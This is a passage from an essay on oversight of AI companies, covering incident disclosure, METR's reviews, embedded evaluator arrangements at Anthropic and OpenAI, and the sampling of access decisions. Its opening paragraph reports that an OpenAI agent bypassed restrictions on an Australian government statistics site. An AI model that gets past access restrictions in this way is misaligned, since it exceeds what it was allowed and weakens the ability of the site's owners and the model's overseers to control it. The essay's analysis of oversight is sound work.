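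Outsiders may learn of an incident much later than a company's own committee. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site in June and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. Under the company's current disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication. When people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, so the internal group that advises on safeguards can also determine what the public learns when they fail.

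Outside assessors can partly fill the gap. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write before they answer. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR saw, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed as Anthropic prepared to revise the report. These are good practices, but the reviews came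 out on 8 May, more than two months after the end of February. At that pace, an assessor's findings inform the next release decision more often than the current one.

Embedded evaluators should be faster because they are already inside the company. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access much like its own employees'. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

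| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR staff; other evaluators get less access | Four organisations |
| What they may examine | Employee-like access | Matters within a scope agreed with each |
| What they may publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Their own findings, independently |
| What the company may hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it may also ask for a delay |
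| Power over training or release | None | None |

Anthropic's arrangement seems better for finding unexpected problems, since parties who fix the scope in advance have to assume they already know where to look. OpenAI's brings in several organisations with different methods, so one may catch a problem that another misses. Either company's right to redact could matter more than it sounds, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October assessment suggest. Delays can matter just as much. If evaluators find a flaw a week before a release and the company asks them to wait a month, the public reads about it three weeks after the model comes out.

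Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners work for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and METR's staff do not have that backing. If the company ignores a warning, they can publish what they found, and a board or a regulator with the power to act may then use it.

Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they worked with outsiders only as their jobs required, and that OpenAI was writing its internal policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, for which Korbak was METR's technical contact. Their account is disputed. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal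 as a reason to cut METR's access, but it included METR in its November agreements.

Their request for clear written procedures makes sense regardless of who was right about the dismissals. Employees who learn only afterwards what they were allowed to share will probably share too little. A company that wants its judges well informed therefore needs a fixed rule, such as a list of what staff may show an evaluator without asking permission.

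### How volume divides the work

The Oversight Board received 1.3 million appeals in 2022. Spending an hour on each would have kept about 720 people working full-time for a year. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users faces far more borderline requests than the Board gets appeals, so software has to handle nearly all of them.

Release decisions, by contrast, are few enough to review thoroughly. Suppose a company releases ten major models a year and each of ten committee members spends a 40-hour week on every one. That comes to 4,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Adding a review before staff use each model would double the figure, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford. Lack of time is therefore a poor excuse for rushing a release review, though the real reason may be a rival's launch date.

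A body can also apply one judgment many times. Meta keeps a bank of forbidden images and automatically removes copies of anything in it. Of the two nude images, the American one was already in the bank, but the Indian one was not, because Meta had relied on press reports to decide what to add and the press had not covered it. Software can remove copies of an image that a person has already judged, but it can handle a new image that merely resembles the first only if somebody has written a rule about which resemblances count.

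Some decisions come in the hundreds or thousands, far fewer than the billions of requests but more than the handful of releases. They include which security firms may use a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI runs vetted-access programmes of this kind for cyber defence and the life sciences. Staff can apply written criteria to each applicant, and a committee can check a sample of their decisions.

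Sampling works well for common mistakes. If a committee examines 200 decisions chosen at random and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1.5 per cent. The committee has to choose the sample itself, because a manager could leave out embarrassing files.

Reviewing a sample of approvals is a very poor way to catch rare disasters. If one approval in 100,000 gives a dangerous person what they need, a sample of 200 has about one chance in 500 of including it. The committee would do better to work on the criteria for the most dangerous requests, so that staff or software can refuse them without having to judge each case.
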